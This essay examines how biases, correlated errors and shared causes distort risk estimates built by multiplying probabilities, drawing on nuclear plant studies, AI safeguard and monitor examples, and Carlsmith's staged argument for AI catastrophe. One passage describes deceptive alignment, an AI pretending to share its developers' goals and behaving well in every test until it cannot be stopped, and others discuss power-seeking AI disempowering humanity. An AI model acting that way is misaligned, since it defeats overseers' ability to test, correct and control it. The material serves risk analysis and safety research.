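Suppose a bias shifts the log-odds of each estimate upward, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. For rare events, this acts like an ordinary relative bias in the probability. For near-certain events, the probability hardly changes, but the chance that the event does not happen falls by about a third. In general, a small shift d in log-odds changes a probability p by a relative amount of about (1 − p) × d. The elasticity of a product is therefore the sum of (1 − p) over its factors, rather than the number of factors, as it would be for a relative bias.

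If Carlsmith's 5 per cent is treated as the product of six equal steps, each step is about 0.61, and raising the odds of each by half raises the total to about 12 per cent. The elasticity of the total with respect to the odds is the sum of (1 − p) over the steps, which is 2.4. Splitting the argument into twenty equal steps with the same product raises the sum to 2.8, and it can never exceed ln(1/0.05), about 3.0. For a relative bias in the probabilities, the elasticity equals the number of steps, so it is six in the first example and has no upper limit as steps are added.

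Whether extra steps make an argument much more fragile therefore depends on the kind of error assessors make. If they underestimate the probability of every step by 10 per cent, however likely the step is, the error compounds and becomes large in long arguments. If they shift the odds of each step instead, the error levels off as steps are added. The difference matters less in the two-route example, where the inputs are mostly small. Raising all the odds by 20 per cent gives a total of 0.0100, while raising all the probabilities by 20 per cent gives 0.0107.

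A third pattern is the pull towards the middle found in the psychological experiments, where people might estimate a probability of 0.95 as 0.86 and one of 0.05 as 0.14. Multiplying six steps of 0.95 gives 0.74, but multiplying six of 0.86 gives only 0.40. The pull therefore makes a long argument from likely steps look too weak, whereas in the marble experiment it made a pair of rare draws look far too likely.

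### Ratios and opposite biases

A bias can disappear when the result is a ratio. Suppose that an assessor compares the risk with AI to the risk without it, and each is a product of four factors. If all eight estimates are wrong by a factor f, the ratio is

(f⁴ × risk with AI) ÷ (f⁴ × risk without AI)

and f⁴ cancels, however large it is. Murray and colleagues report most of their results as ratios to a baseline without AI, so an error in, say, the number of ransomware gangs would drop out if it affected both figures equally. Their baselines, however, rest largely on past data, while the AI figures rest on judgements about what future systems will allow. A bias in those judgements stays in the ratio at full size.

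In mixed trees the cancellation is usually partial. In the two-route example, removing account screening would raise route 1 from 0.002 to 0.02 and the total from 0.007 to 0.025, so screening cuts the risk to 28 per cent of what it would otherwise be. If the true inputs are all 20 per cent higher, the totals are 0.0107 and 0.036, and the ratio is 29.6 per cent. The original totals were about a third too low, but the ratio changed by less than two percentage points. The developer could trust the estimate of how much screening helps and still be wrong about whether the model meets the tolerance, because the tolerance is a limit on the level of risk.

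Opposite biases can also offset each other. In a product, an estimate 25 per cent too high cancels one that is 20 per cent too low, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. In a sum, the bias in each route's estimate counts in proportion to that route's share of the risk, so overestimating a minor route does little to offset underestimating a major one.

An estimate of total risk can be nearly right even when the estimates for each route are wrong. Suppose each right value on route 1 is 20 per cent higher than its estimate, and each right value on route 2 is 20 per cent lower. The right total is 0.0067, close to the original 0.007. But route 2 carries only 48 per cent of the risk, not the 71 per cent originally estimated, and a developer who spent most of the safety budget on protecting the weights would have chosen badly. An assessor can't assume that biases in opposite directions will offset each other,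 and has to estimate how large they are and where they fall in the tree.

### Multiplying medians or best guesses

Even when every expert's judgement is sound, an analyst can introduce a bias by taking the wrong number from it. If an attack step works either 1 per cent or 50 per cent of the time, and both rates are equally plausible, the chance that it works on the next attempt is their mean, 25.5 per cent. Expected harm likewise depends on means. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance for nuclear risk assessment, advises using means as inputs. The product of the means equals the mean of the product if the inputs are independent, but Deng explains that this equality fails when they share an uncertain parameter.

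People asked for a best guess often give something other than the mean. They may give the median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, or the mode, which is the most likely value. For a quantity with a long upper tail, such as the damage from a cyberattack, both are below the mean.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, shows how large the gap can be. If the bell curve has centre μ and spread σ, then

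median = e^μ

95th percentile = e^(μ + 1.645σ)

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

QuantEcon's *Fault Tree Uncertainties*, an online lecture, gives the formula for the mean of a lognormal and the rule that μ and σ² both add when independent lognormal quantities multiply. Suppose an expert thinks the 95th percentile of a factor is ten times its median. Then 1.645σ = ln 10, so σ is 1.40, and the mean is e^(σ²/2), or about 2.7, times the median. With three such independent factors, the mean of the product is about 19 times the product of the medians. An analyst who multiplies the medians gets the correct median for the product but understates the expected harm by a factor of about 19.

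Multiplying modes produces a far larger error. For this distribution, the mean of a single factor is 19 times its mode, and for three factors the product of the means is about 6,800 times the product of the modes.

These spreads are not unusual. NASA lists data from the Space Shuttle risk assessment for a burst disk, a part designed to rupture under pressure. Its median failure rate is 6.58 per million hours, with a 95th percentile 15 times as high and a mean of 25.5. Because the mean is about 3.9 times the median, an analyst who multiplied the medians for two independent parts with this much uncertainty would get about a fifteenth of the right mean.

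When estimates are added, as in this OR combination, the factor by which the total is off is an average of the factors for the parts. A QuantEcon lecture gives the example of a hoist at a nuclear waste facility that fails if any of 14 parts fails. With the lecture's parameters, adding the parts' median failure rates gives about 160 failures per billion years, and adding the means gives about 338. Using medians makes the total too low by a factor of 2.1, and the individual parts too low by factors of 2.0 to 2.9.

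The most extreme gap between median and mean comes from a question with very little data, how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains. The Drake equation estimates this number by multiplying seven factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, collected published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The results had a median of 100 civilisations and a mean of 53 million.

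"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" shows that a correct mean can mislead. In its made-up example, nine independent factors could each be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and their product is the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Multiplying the means of 0.1 gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 such stars on average. If the chance were exactly one in a billion, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Allowing for the uncertainty in the factors raises that probability to about 21 per cent. The average is still 100 because a minority of cases have very many inhabited stars. An assessor who wants the chance that at least one disaster happens therefore needs the whole distribution as well as the expected number of disasters.

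When each step is likely, multiplying best guesses can instead overstate the probability that all the steps happen. Suppose that each of six steps most likely has a probability of 0.95, but there is a 10 per cent chance that something is badly wrong and the probability is only 0.3. The mean for each step is then 0.885. Multiplying the six best guesses gives 0.74, while multiplying the six means gives 0.48, assuming the doubts about each step are independent.

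Cautious values compound too. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* points out that multiplying upper-percentile values of independent inputs gives a result at a still higher percentile. With three lognormal factors of equal spread, the product of the 95th percentiles is at about the 99.8th percentile. If each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, that result is about 53 times the mean of the three factors' product. Describing it as a 95 per cent upper bound greatly understates how cautious it is.

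Murray and colleagues take some care over this. They cite research showing that experts tend to report modes, and call it "statistically unsound" to combine the modes directly. They ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess, fit a distribution to the answers, and sample from it. For quantities they use the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

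If the number of attackers is most likely 200 but could be from 100 to 1,500, the mean is 400, twice the best guess. In the ransomware model, the human experts' answers were so skewed that the mean total risk was above the 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they probably still underestimate total risk where rare, very large losses matter most, because their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and not the full variation in losses.

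With this method, the result depends heavily on the width of the ranges. In the espionage scenario, the risk model gave a lower risk with current AI than with none, for two reasons. The language model supplying the estimates predicted that current tools would slightly hinder such skilled attackers, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. It also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the attackers example, suppose that AI raises the best guess from 200 to 220 but the new range is only 150 to 300. The mean then falls from 400 to about 222, so the risk model shows AI reducing the number of attackers by 45 per cent even though the estimator expected it to rise.

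## Correlated errors and dependent events

The arithmetic so far has covered two extremes, a bias that every estimate shares and random errors that are independent of one another. Most real errors lie somewhere in between, because two estimates may rest on the same data but come from different people, or come from the same person but rest on different data. The events in an assessment can also depend on one another. This is a separate problem from correlated errors, because the events would still be dependent even if the assessor knew the right values and the errors disappeared.

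Errors can be correlated when a developer asks the same language model to estimate the probability that refusals fail and the probability that a thief steals the weights. If the language model underrates attackers in general, both estimates will be too low. But a user who gets past the refusals is no closer to the weights, so the events themselves are independent.

Safeguard failures are dependent events if the developer backs up the model's refusals with a filter built on the same base model. A prompt in a language that the base model handles badly may get past both. The developer could know each safeguard's exact failure rate and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often both fail on the same prompt.

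Deceptive alignment can cause both dependent events and correlated errors. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss this condition, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until they can no longer stop it. Several training methods meant to make AI safe would then fail together. Risk estimates based on tests would also all be too low, since the system would behave well in every test.

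### How shared errors add up

An estimate's log-error is the natural logarithm of its error factor. For small errors it is close to the proportional error, so a log-error of 0.1 means the estimate is about 10 per cent too high. Suppose n estimates each have a log-error with variance σ², and any two log-errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The log-error of a product is the sum of the log-errors. The variance of a sum contains each term's own variance, which gives nσ², and a covariance for every ordered pair of terms. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρσ². The total is

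variance = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The spread is the square root of this, and the table shows it for ten estimates with σ = 0.1. The last column gives the relative spread when the analyst instead adds ten estimates of equal size.

| Correlation ρ | Spread of the product's log-error | As a factor | Spread of a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 4% |
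| 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10% |

When ρ = 1, the errors act as a bias of unknown direction. The product is typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.7, even though each estimate is typically off by only 10 per cent. As before, the percentage error of a sum is no larger than that of a single estimate.

Even weak correlation between errors can matter in a long argument. With n estimates and a correlation of ρ between each pair of errors, the correlations contribute as much variance as the individual errors once n reaches 1 + 1/ρ, which is 11 estimates for a correlation of 0.1. Nobody could detect a correlation that small by comparing a few pairs of estimates.

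Correlated errors also limit how much an assessor gains by asking more people. If each estimate has variance σ² and each pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred experts' estimates has a standard deviation of 0.071, compared with 0.1 for one expert. The same limit applies to reviewers who all read the same argument, such as Carlsmith's.

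Correlation helps in a ratio, where shared errors cancel: the log-error of one estimate divided by another has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ).

### One uncertain rate behind two components

A shared error can also change the mean of a product. Nuclear analysts call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. A 2013 draft of the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* credits Apostolakis and Kaplan with describing it in 1981.

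Suppose a developer installs two monitors of the same design. Tests have left two equally likely possibilities: the design misses 2 per cent of attacks, or it misses 18 per cent. Whichever figure is right, the two monitors miss attacks independently. If it is 2 per cent, both miss 0.04 per cent of attacks, and if it is 18 per cent, both miss 3.24 per cent. The average of those is 1.64 per cent. The developer would get only 1 per cent by squaring the mean miss rate of 10 per cent.

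In general, if X is the uncertain failure probability that two components share, the mean probability that both fail is

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

In the example, the squared mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0064, for a total of 0.0164. The total exceeds the squared mean because squaring gives more weight to the bad possibility.

From the developer's point of view, the misses are dependent. If the first monitor misses an attack, the 18 per cent miss rate becomes more likely, and the probability that the second also misses rises from 0.10 to 0.164. This dependence comes only from not knowing the miss rate, so once the developer has run enough tests to settle it, a miss by one monitor gives no further information about the other.

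The NRC's final guidance (2017) uses the example of a system with two valves that fails if neither opens. Using data from Apostolakis and Kaplan, the NRC calculates a mean failure probability of 6.0 in a million when the valves share one failure rate, and 2.3 in a million when their estimates are treated as unrelated. Treating the estimates as unrelated understates the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance by a factor of about 50, so the result also looks far more certain than it is.

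The effect grows quickly with the uncertainty and the number of components. If the logarithm of a lognormal quantity has standard deviation σ, the mean of the product of n copies is e^(n(n − 1)σ²/2) times the product of their means. When the 95th percentile is three times the median, this factor is about 1.6 for two components and 3.8 for three. When it is ten times the median, the factor is about 7 for two components and 360 for three.

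Analysts usually estimate such means by simulation, drawing a value for each uncertain input in each of many runs. To represent a shared rate, the program must draw it once per run and use that value for every component that shares it, because drawing a fresh value for each component treats the estimates as unrelated.

The NRC also warns of a problem in large models, where software often saves time by discarding cut sets with very low frequencies, such as those below one in a billion per year. A cut set whose components share a rate may fall below that limit only because the program ignored the correlation, and its whole contribution is then left out of the total.

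In several full plant models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised the total frequency of core damage by less than 10 per cent, because cut sets with shared rates made up little of the risk. EPRI calculated that, for pairs of components, these cut sets must make up about 18 per cent of the risk to raise the total by 10 per cent if the 95th percentile of the shared rate is three times the median. If it is ten times the median, about 2 per cent is enough. The effect can be significant in particular accident sequences, such as those that start when several valves rupture together. AI estimates tend to have wide ranges, so a few steps that depend on the same uncertain judgement could distort the total.

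### Two pumps

Deng uses one example to show both correlated errors and dependent events. A plant has two motor-driven pumps and needs at least one of them to run for 24 hours. The mean failure rate is 5.8 per million hours, so each pump has a mean probability of 1.39 in 10,000 of failing in that time.

| Treatment | Probability that both pumps fail | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated estimates, independent failures | 1.94 × 10⁻⁸ | |
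| One uncertain failure rate for both pumps | 5.81 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 times |
| Common-cause failures | 9.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 160 times |

The first row is the squared mean. The second adds the variance, 3.88 × 10⁻⁸, because the analyst estimates the rate for both pumps from the same data. Deng describes the uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities. Its variance is the squared mean divided by a shape parameter α, so using the same rate for both pumps multiplies the result by 1 + 1/α. Deng takes α as 0.5 from industry data, which gives a factor of 3 for two pumps and 15 for three.

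More data would remove most of this increase. In the standard Bayesian update for a failure rate, each observed failure adds 1 to α. After ten failures, α would be 10.5 and the factor about 1.1. Deng's figures for emergency diesel generators, whose failure rate is less uncertain relative to its size, show an increase of about 1.5 times.

The third row has a different source, a single cause that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of parts or a maintenance mistake. In Deng's calculation, about 6.7 per cent of one pump's failures also disable the other, and 6.7 per cent of 1.39 in 10,000 is about 9.3 in a million. This figure leaves out pumps that happen to fail separately on the same day, but adding those would change it by less than 1 per cent. To lower the risk of losing both pumps, the plant would have to make a physical change, such as buying the second pump from another manufacturer,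 because knowing the failure rate exactly would not reduce it.

Treating the pumps as independent would understate the probability that both fail by a factor of nearly 500. A shared bias in the two individual failure probabilities would cause an equally large error only if it made each about 22 times too low.

### Whether the usual treatment is too cautious

Not everyone accepts the second row of that table. In *Problems with correlated data*, Wilson and Hunt (2000) call data correlated when two components take their failure rates from the same distribution. They argue that risk analysts misunderstand when data count as correlated, and that the standard theory is overly cautious even when analysts apply it as intended. They recommend treating the data as uncorrelated, which they say gives a more realistic result that still overestimates the failure frequency.

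Whether they are right depends on what that distribution describes. In *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, a letter about the Reactor Safety Study, Parry (1981) distinguished two kinds of uncertainty in the study's data. One is uncertainty about an unknown value that is the same everywhere, and the other is real variation between plants or components.

The monitor example can test the objection. The same two figures, 2 and 18 per cent, could describe three situations:

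- All monitors of this design have the same miss rate, and nobody knows which figure it is. Both monitors miss 1.64 per cent of attacks on average.
- Half of the monitors that leave the factory are good and half are bad, and the developer picks two at random. Both miss 1 per cent of attacks on average.
- Half of all developers set their monitors up well and half badly, and each developer treats both monitors alike. Across developers, both monitors miss 1.64 per cent of attacks on average.

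Wilson and Hunt are right about the second situation, where the usual treatment overstates the risk by 64 per cent, but wrong about the other two. Their claim that the uncorrelated answer of 1 per cent is still cautious does not hold in general. That answer is exactly right in the second situation, which leaves no margin, and too low in the other two. It would be too high only if the source data overstated the miss rate, or if a bad first monitor made a good second one more likely.

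Real data usually mix these situations, in which case only the shared part of the variance belongs in the calculation. If half the variance in Deng's example came from differences between individual pumps, the second row would be 3.88 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 5.81 × 10⁻⁸. The dispute matters little for these pumps, given the size of the third row.

Estimates of how often AI safeguards fail probably share much of their error. A developer might estimate two failure rates from the same set of simulated attacks without knowing how much more skilled real attackers are. The same unknown skill gap would then affect both estimates. If the developer instead took the figures from a survey of many companies' filters, much of the spread would come from real differences between filters, and Wilson and Hunt's advice would be closer to correct.

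### Models of common-cause failure

The simplest way to handle a shared cause is to add it to the fault tree as a separate event. If a power cut would stop two pumps, for example, the analyst adds the power cut and treats the remaining failures as independent. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) lists shared causes that engineers look for, including manufacture, location, vibration, humidity and fire. If one of these can disable every component in a minimal cut set, it can cause the top event by itself, so even a cut set of four events is in effect a single point of failure.

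Analysts also need to allow for shared causes that nobody has named. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable the whole group, and the rest are independent. If each of n components fails with probability Q, then

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Dung and Mai consider ten AI safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, so nine of the safeguards add no protection. The table also includes an intermediate case, with β = 0.1.

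| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 |

After the third safeguard, further ones hardly help. The probability cannot fall below βQ, however many the developer adds.

The beta factor also changes how biases compound. Suppose the developer estimates that each of the ten safeguards fails 10 per cent of the time, but the true rate is 12 per cent. If the failures are independent, the true joint probability is 6.2 times the developer's estimate. With β = 0.1, it is only 1.2 times the estimate, because the result is nearly βQ, which contains Q once instead of ten times. An assessment that allows for common causes therefore gives a much higher risk but is much less sensitive to small biases in the failure rates. It is sensitive to β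 instead, and a given percentage error in β produces nearly the same percentage error in the result.

The alpha-factor model, which Deng uses, allows a shared cause to disable some of a group and not all of it. Here α₁ is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly one component, α₂ the fraction that disable exactly two, and so on. (These fractions have nothing to do with the shape parameter above.) For a pair, the share of one component's failures that also take out the other is

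2α₂ ÷ (α₁ + 2α₂)

The 2 is there because one event that disables both pumps causes two pump failures. If 35 of every 1,000 failure events disable both pumps, those events account for 70 of the 1,035 pump failures, or about 6.8 per cent. For a pair, this share equals β. The models differ for larger groups. In the alpha-factor model, an attack that beats three of five safeguards has its own fraction, α₃, but in the beta-factor model every shared cause disables all five.

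Nuclear analysts estimate these fractions from decades of recorded equipment failures. AI safeguards are too new, and change too often, to have a comparable record, so an assessor has to judge how much the safeguards have in common. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", but layers can be separate without being independent.

Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, to see whether the techniques share weaknesses. They judge reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to be vulnerable to five of the conditions. These include deceptive alignment and extreme or discontinuous growth in AI capabilities. Such growth defeats the technique once a model's answers are too advanced for people to rate accurately. Two related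 techniques, in which AI systems supply the ratings or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, are vulnerable to the same five conditions, although the main danger they face from growing capabilities is a sudden jump between one generation of AI and the next. A developer that used all three techniques would have far less protection than three independent layers would give.

Other combinations overlap less. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers directly adjust a model's internal activity. In Dung and Mai's table, these two techniques share only one weakness, which is that a model may carry its safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and give no probabilities. Two techniques that share a weakness may still rarely fail together if the condition that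 exposes it is rare or usually defeats only one of them.

### When the shared cause varies in strength

Many shared causes vary in strength. An earthquake shakes every component in a nuclear plant at once, but a weak one may break nothing and a strong one may break nearly everything. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, report that analysts handle this crudely, assuming that identical components next to each other all fail if one does, which can overstate the risk. They assume that different components, or similar ones in separate places, fail independently, which can understate it. Budnitz and colleagues recommend separating the factors that affect all the components from those that affect only one, and calculating the chance of joint failure from both.

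Attackers' skill plays a similar part for AI safeguards. In an invented example, 90 per cent of attackers are weak and beat each of two safeguards 5 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent are strong and beat each one 55 per cent of the time. For any given attacker, success against one safeguard does not affect success against the other. Each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time overall, since 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1. Both fail with probability

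0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325

This is more than three times the 0.01 that independence would give. The formula, a squared mean plus a variance, is the same as for the state-of-knowledge correlation, but here the variance comes from real differences between attackers, so no amount of testing would remove it.

### What a conditional estimate has to include

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct for any events, dependent or not. Assessors who use conditional estimates therefore sometimes say they have not assumed independence, but this is true only if they take the condition into account when they choose each number.

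In the two-route example, the developer assigned a probability of 0.1 to account screening failing, given that refusals had failed. If this figure came from testing screening on ordinary suspicious accounts, it is an unconditional failure rate labeled as conditional, and the product is the same as if the developer had assumed independence.

With the mix of attackers above, the probability that an attacker who has beaten the refusals also beats screening is 0.0325 ÷ 0.1, or 0.325, because that attacker is probably one of the strong ones. Route 1 then has probability 0.1 × 0.325 × 0.2 = 0.0065, and the total rises from 0.007 to 0.0115, above the tolerance of 0.01. Even this total is probably too low, because about 93 per cent of the attackers who beat both safeguards are strong, and their chance of going on to succeed may well be higher than 0.2.

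The developer can measure a conditional rate by testing the second safeguard only on attempts that got past the first. If 100 of 1,000 simulated attacks beat the refusals, the conditional rate is the share of those 100 that also beat screening. The test will miss the dependence unless the simulated attackers vary in skill as much as real ones do. When the estimate comes from an expert instead, the expert should be told what has already gone wrong and asked what that suggests about the attacker. Nuclear analysts take a blunter precaution by setting minimum values for the joint probability of several operator errors.

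Good conditional estimates account for dependence between events, but they don't correct correlated errors. If one team supplies every figure on route 1 and consistently underestimates attackers, all of its conditional estimates will be too low, and the errors will multiply as before.

### Bounds when nobody knows the dependence

Sometimes an assessor knows how often each safeguard fails but has no idea how the failures relate. The Fréchet bounds give the full range of possible answers. For events with probabilities a and b,

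max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

Ferson and colleagues give a short proof of the first line. The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit holds because P(A and B) equals a + b − P(A or B), and P(A or B) is at most 1. These are the tightest bounds possible without more information, because each limit is reached under some form of dependence.

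For two safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time, the possibilities are as follows.

| Relation between the failures | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 0.20 |
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| The mix of weak and strong attackers | 0.0325 | 0.1675 |
| They always coincide | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Dependence can change an AND combination by a factor of ten or more, but it changes this OR combination by a factor of two at most. When failures tend to coincide, it is more likely that every safeguard fails and less likely that at least one does. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk for a set of backups and slightly overstates it for a list of separate routes to disaster.

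An assessor can often narrow the range by ruling out one direction of dependence. If two safeguards share a base model, the assessor can reasonably assume that when one fails, the other is no less likely to fail. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, both then fail together between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, with independence as the best case. More rarely, one safeguard's failure makes the other's less likely. Ferson and colleagues mention a pair of safety systems in which one always starts first and takes most of the wear, so the other stays in good condition. A developer could aim for something similar by designing a second safeguard specifically for attacks that beat the first.

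A correlation coefficient r between the two events gives a single figure within the bounds. One formula that Ferson and colleagues describe is

P(A and B) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of only 0.11 therefore roughly doubles that chance compared with independent failures. A slight correlation raises the chance by a larger factor when failures are rarer. For two safeguards that each fail one time in a thousand, a correlation of 0.1 raises it about a hundredfold.

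Ferson and colleagues warn that r cannot be chosen freely. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, r must lie between −0.339 and 0.831, and putting −1 into the formula gives a negative probability. The answer also depends on how correlation is defined. With r = 0.2, this formula gives a probability of 0.101 that both events occur, while another that Ferson and colleagues describe gives 0.0695, not far above the 0.0638 for independent events.

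Analysts can carry intervals like these through a whole fault tree, and probability bounds analysis extends the idea to uncertain quantities. In the two-route example, suppose that screening fails 10 per cent of the time overall and the developer knows nothing about how screening failures relate to refusal failures. The probability that both fail is then between 0 and 0.1. If an attempt that gets past both succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the probability of success through route 1 is between 0 and 0.02, and adding route 2 gives a total between 0.005 and 0.025.

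The tolerance of 0.01 falls inside that range, so the developer cannot tell from the failure rates alone whether the model passes. But the developer doesn't need to know the dependence exactly, because with the other figures fixed, the total stays below 0.01 as long as screening fails in fewer than 25 per cent of the attempts that have already got past the refusals.

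## Staged arguments for and against AI catastrophe

A dozen reviewers and a panel of experienced forecasters have given their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps, so his argument offers a rare chance to see how small biases affect a real assessment. Critics also use it as an example when they argue that assessments that multiply the probabilities of many steps give answers that are too low.

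### Six estimates and one small shift

The table gives Carlsmith's original estimate for each step. The last column adds 0.3 to the log-odds of every step, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With 0.3 added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning AI systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 71.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 84.4% |
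| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 47.4% |
| Some deployed systems seek power, with high impact | 65% | 71.5% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 47.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 96.2% |
| All six | 5.1% | 9.3% |

No step moves by more than 7.4 percentage points, but the result rises by about 80 per cent. The same shift downwards lowers the result to 2.6 per cent. A shift of 0.35 upwards raises it to Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10 per cent. The note announcing that revision gives no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell whether Carlsmith changed them all a little or one a lot.

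Carlsmith does not claim this level of precision. Using low values at every step gave a total of about 1 per cent, and using high values gave about 40 per cent. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind.

Carlsmith's estimates for steps 3, 4 and 5 could share an error because all three depend partly on how well people respond to warning signs. He gives step 3 only 40 per cent partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment, and because companies would face lawsuits and public anger. Step 4 could fail because people will probably have seen smaller accidents and reacted to them. Step 5 could fail because the world might respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Someone slightly too optimistic about these responses will set all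 three estimates too low, and adding 0.3 to the log-odds of those three alone raises the total to 7.9 per cent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to arguments of this kind is older than Carlsmith's report. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for US president. Silver gave each a 50 per cent chance, which makes about 2 per cent overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Prediction markets put his chance of passing the other two at 74 per cent, while Silver's figures implied 25 per cent. That month Yudkowsky argued in a post, *The multiple stage fallacy*, that people can make almost any event look unlikely in this way. The post describes three mistakes, and an argument can contain one without the others.

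One mistake is to estimate a late stage without accounting for what success in the earlier ones would imply. If Trump has won four stages, he is probably a strong candidate. Keeping Silver's first four stages and using the markets' 74 per cent for the rest raises the original forecast from 1.6 to 4.6 per cent. Some of that gap may not be Silver's error, because by March traders had also seen months of polls and results that nobody could have deduced from the four wins alone.

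Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule for conditional probabilities update too little on a success they have only imagined. Suppose an assessor gives equal weight to two views, one in which each of six steps has a 90 per cent chance and one in which each has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that all six steps happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 27 per cent. Using the average of 70 per cent for each step instead gives 12 per cent. Once five steps have happened, the first view is very probably right, and the sixth step has an 88 per cent chance. An assessor who enters 70 per cent for every step has not conditioned on the earlier steps. The same arithmetic applies to the two monitors with one uncertain miss rate.

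Another mistake is to treat stages as necessary when they are not. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious wiki article that calls the fallacy "purported", points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was the sixth. Carlsmith's argument has similar gaps. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith accepts this, describes the product as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The correction is small because most AI takeover scenarios include most of the steps. For example, humanity can hardly lose control to power-seeking systems unless some systems have sought power.

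Finally, people avoid probabilities near 1. After Trump's four wins, the markets' 74 per cent implied roughly 90 per cent for one remaining stage and 80 per cent for the other. Yudkowsky notes how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market to support them. When each estimate is slightly too low, the errors compound as the estimates are multiplied, and a sceptic can lower the product further by listing more stages.

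It is hard to say whether Carlsmith made this last mistake. Four of the six estimates lie between 40 and 65 per cent, and reluctance to go above 90 per cent would distort them badly if the right values are near 100 per cent, as Soares believes, but not if they really are in the middle. Looking at the form of the argument can't settle this, because the answer depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which the argument was meant to help estimate.

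### The case for multiplying anyway

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so any error must lie in the list of steps or in the numbers. But in the post, Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in this style, and the wiki article quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology".

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) replied to that advice. Kaufman had estimated the probability that cronyics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky had called this estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that the probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said, and that there was only one plausible route to revival. Kaufman was also not looking for reasons to say no, having wanted cryonics to work and chosen a threshold for signing up before doing the calculation.

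Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising successes. A comment under Yudkowsky's post shows why. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance of getting frozen and staying frozen without mishap. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make nearly all the later obstacles look smaller too. Kaufman's list had around 30 items, and few people could rethink each of them in light of all the others.

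Kaufman pointed out that two bad examples are too few to judge the method in general. Businesses regularly estimate what fraction of visitors will buy something by multiplying the fractions who get through each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall fraction directly. The comparison is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, since a business can measure each fraction on thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for the disempowerment of humanity.

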